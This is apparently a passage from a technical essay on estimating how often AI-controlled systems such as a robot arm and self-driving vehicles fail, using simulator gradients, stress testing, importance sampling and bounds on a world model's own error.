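How much this matters depends on the task. Shu and colleagues used both gradients to adjust the stiffness of a chain until its motion matched a target. When the target came from the same unfinished solver, the two gradients did about equally well with two or more rounds. When it came from a fully solved simulation, the exact gradient did better in all 40 trials at one, two and four rounds. An engineer should therefore compare the gradient with finite differences of the simulator at the settings in use.

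The conflict between realism and useful gradients is particularly clear when simulating contact. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) notes that as a simulator's contacts become stiff enough to match real ones, its gradients become highly variable. But Kučera and Zimmermann (2026) report progress in *Ostrich*, with a simulator that stays as accurate as a standard one even when its time steps are up to 50 times longer. They used its gradients to plan a ten-second movement over uneven terrain.

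### Gradients through the policy

The gradient must also include the AI system's reactions. Let the arm's deviation still grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, but let the policy observe it and correct 0.7x each time:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.5xₜ − 0.7xₜ + 0.5uₜ = 0.8xₜ + 0.5uₜ.

The deviation now shrinks by itself, and its final standard deviation is 0.83. If failure means x ≥ 3, β is 3.6. The design point consists mostly of late pushes because the policy has time to correct the early ones. The last push is 2.16.

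If the software differentiates the physics but treats the policy's actions as fixed, it computes the derivative with respect to the first push as 1,100 instead of 0.007. The search then looks for a failure caused by early pushes. In that direction, the arm does not fail until a distance of 96.

Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found in *KING* that such incomplete gradients can be good enough to cause collisions. They tested self-driving programs in a traffic simulator by changing the steering and acceleration of other cars to bring them closer to the tested car. Their gradient passes only through a simple model of how cars move and skips the driving policy and the camera. The method's success rate at producing collisions was 20% higher than that of searches without gradients.

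For one policy, they could also compute the complete gradient, but with a fixed computing budget it gave worse results because each gradient took much longer to compute. They still expect the part that the incomplete gradient omits to become more important as policies become more robust. The arm example suggests the same, since a gradient that ignores the policy's corrections becomes more misleading as the policy gets better at correcting disturbances.

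Hanselmann and colleagues wanted plausible crashes for training, and their objective contains no probability density, so it does not define β. Dawson and colleagues use a density, and their sampler favours failures that are both likely and severe. It also differentiates through the simulated camera images. They report that gradients led to solutions with up to ten times lower cost in up to half as many iterations. Their method produces a varied set of failures and a repaired policy, but it does not estimate p.

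An earlier method, from *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020), does estimate p. It uses the gradient of the margin to move samples towards failure and does not need second derivatives. It outperformed the competing methods in tests on rocket design, a comparison of two learned navigation systems, and a formally verified system whose operating conditions had changed.

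### A commercial trucking system

Commercial software often provides no gradient. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck as a black box. In the simulation, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane while random errors at every time step distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

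One search method, adaptive stress testing, trains a second AI system to choose the errors, rewards it for likely errors, and penalizes it for runs without a collision. The other, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a diffusion model on the 30% of error sequences that bring the vehicles closest together, draws new sequences from it, and repeats the process.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
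|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Both methods found collisions that 26 hours of plain Monte Carlo had missed. But the collision rates of 94.6% and 3.1% were measured under deliberately altered errors. Converting them into a failure probability would require an importance weight for every run, and Warner and colleagues do not report these weights. The only direct evidence about p is the Monte Carlo result, which is compatible with any value up to about 0.15%.

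The last column shows that stress testing did not find the most likely failures, although its reward is higher for likelier ones. Its error sequences were far less probable than those from the diffusion model. Many also followed the same pattern, which included an unnecessary shift to the right before the shift to the left that caused the collision.

Warner and colleagues assumed a distribution for the sensor errors rather than measuring a real sensor. They chose a normal distribution as an upper limit, with a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance in the direction of travel, and argue that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe. This argument holds only if the real errors are no more persistent than the assumed ones. In the arm example, halving the size of the pushes but giving any two of them a correlation of 0.3 raises p from 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.0029. The same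 concern applies to the truck, because these collisions needed errors with a consistent bias to the left.

### Discrete choices

Many events in a world model are discrete, such as a gearbox shifting, a component breaking, or a planner choosing one route over another. G can jump at such a point, and the gradient on one side gives no information about the other side.

If there are only a few possibilities, the engineer can treat each one separately and combine the results:

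p = Σ P(case) × P(failure in that case).

For example, suppose the robot arm has a worn joint in 1% of tasks, and the worn joint doubles every push. In those tasks β is 1.79 and the failure probability is 0.037. These tasks contribute 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ to the total failure probability, twice as much as all the tasks with a sound joint. A single search that assumed a sound joint would miss most of the risk.

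This approach becomes impractical when choices repeat. One yes-or-no decision at each of 20 steps gives about a million cases. The number grows even faster for language models, which choose each token from tens of thousands.

Khandait and colleagues show how discrete events affect a gradient-guided search. Their method, DiffTilt, trains a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and simulated runs. A second neural network predicts the failure margin, and its gradient steers the diffusion model towards low margins. DiffTilt runs only the most promising input on the real simulator, which confirms every reported failure. The next table compares DiffTilt with FReaK, an established search method that fits a linear surrogate model. Each method had ten attempts, and the numbers in brackets are the average number of simulations per successful attempt.

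| Specification | FReaK | DiffTilt |
|---|---|---|
| First gear stays engaged for 2.5 seconds | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
| Second gear does | 10 (1.3) | 10 (3.5) |
| Third gear does | 10 (1.1) | 10 (12.1) |
| Fourth gear does | 10 (2.4) | 0 |
| Five cars in a row keep their distance | 10 (110.5) | 10 (18.1) |

Khandait and colleagues attribute the two complete failures to the gear signals. Many different inputs produce the same sequence of gears and therefore the same margin, so the gradient gives no direction. On the continuous problem with five cars, DiffTilt needed a sixth as many simulations as FReaK. Like the trucking study, these tests count the failures found without estimating their probability.

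### The model's own error

Everything so far concerns the probability of failure inside the world model. To draw conclusions about the real system, the engineer also needs a bound on the model's error, especially in the rare situations where failures happen.

A limit on the error of the margin would be enough. If the model's G is never wrong by more than e, then

P(G ≤ −e) ≤ true failure probability ≤ P(G ≤ e).

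For the robot arm and e = 1 centimetre, the two bounds are Φ(−4.02) = 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ and Φ(−3.13) = 8.7 × 10⁻⁴. The upper bound is five times the original estimate. Even a reasonably accurate model can be off by 1 centimetre, because an error of half a millimetre in every step, a tenth the size of the random push, adds up to that much.

One can also compare probabilities directly. If every event's probability in the model is within ε of its real probability, the true failure probability is at most p + ε, where p is the model's failure probability. This bound is useful only if ε is about as small as p, and checking that on the real system takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that the real arm fails in at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ of its tasks, an engineer needs about 17,600 runs without a failure, and those runs would support the claim without the world model.

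A learned world model is least reliable in the failure region, where the calculation depends on it most. In a set of 1,000 ordinary runs of the arm, the largest deviation is typically about 7.2, and 84% of such sets contain no run that reaches 8. A model trained on such data has to extrapolate to the failure region. Dawson and colleagues say that learned stand-ins for a whole system are generally unsuitable for rare events because it is difficult to include enough failures in the training data.

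In *∇Mimic*, Lu and Chen (2026) compared the gradients of a learned world model with those of the simulator it imitates. The task was to make a simulated humanoid robot copy human movements. They ran one policy in the simulator and calculated each gradient at the same states with both the simulator and the world model.

The learned model does well on one requirement, bounded gradients, because it is a smooth neural network and the size of its weights limits how steep it can be. The simulator has no such limit, and its gradient grew by a factor of up to 4.9 × 10²¹ over a short sequence when the robot's feet nearly touched.

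On most samples the two gradients also agreed closely, with a median cosine of about 0.9. But on the 0.1% of samples where the simulator's gradient was largest, the learned gradient was typically only about 0.4 times as long, and the median cosine fell to between 0.39 and 0.67. The two gradients sometimes pointed in opposite directions. Small disturbances have the largest effects at these moments, so one would expect many failures to begin there. Training can tolerate these differences, and several successful methods use learned models, but a design-point search depends much more on such moments than training does.

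Searching a learned model for failures also tends to uncover the model's mistakes. Suppose the true margin is 3 at each of 1,000 places, and the model's errors there are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. The model then has a 0.135% chance of wrongly predicting a failure at any one place, which gives an average of 1.35 false failures across all 1,000. A search for the nearest predicted failure may well end at one of these. Adversarial examples show that a neural network's mistakes can lie very close to ordinary inputs.

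DiffTilt has a similar weakness, because it multiplies the density by exp(strength × score) and so magnifies errors in the score. An error of 0.1 changes the density by a factor of 7 at strength 20 and 22,000 at strength 100, the two strengths Khandait and colleagues used for cars. They note that stronger steering finds more failures but may also magnify the model's errors, and they leave a precise analysis to future work.

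False failures do little harm if the engineer can replay them in a trusted simulator or on the real system. Missed failures are more dangerous, because nobody replays an input that the model predicts is safe. A safer approach uses the learned model only to choose where to sample and scores each sample with the trusted simulator. Importance sampling allows this. A poor model then mainly makes the estimate less precise, although it can still cause the sampling to miss whole failure regions.

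### Adversaries and changed conditions

A failure probability also assumes that nobody chooses the inputs. The robot arm fails in 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ of its tasks when the pushes are random, but an opponent who controls them can make it fail every time by applying a push of 0.8 at every step. The design point is the most likely way for random pushes to cause a failure, and it is also the smallest attack that causes one.

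When an opponent chooses the inputs, Φ(−β) is no longer a failure probability, but β is still the distance to the nearest failure point. The arm cannot fail if the opponent can only choose inputs with ‖u‖ below 3.58. This worst-case guarantee requires an accurate world model and proof that no closer failure point exists.

The density can also change without any opponent. A robot may move to a different factory, or other drivers may adapt to self-driving trucks. Even a small shift, to an average push of 0.2, made the arm's failure about 20 times more likely.

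Changing the AI system has a similar effect. Dawson and colleagues point out that repairing a policy makes the failures found earlier out of date. The repaired policy can pass all the old tests and still be vulnerable to new failures, so their method searches again after every repair. A design point is also specific to one version of the policy, and retraining can move it.

A world model's errors are more dangerous if the AI system also uses the model to plan its actions, because the planner will tend to select plans that the model wrongly rates as safe. A failure probability calculated with the same model repeats the error, so checking a plan requires evidence that the planner did not use.
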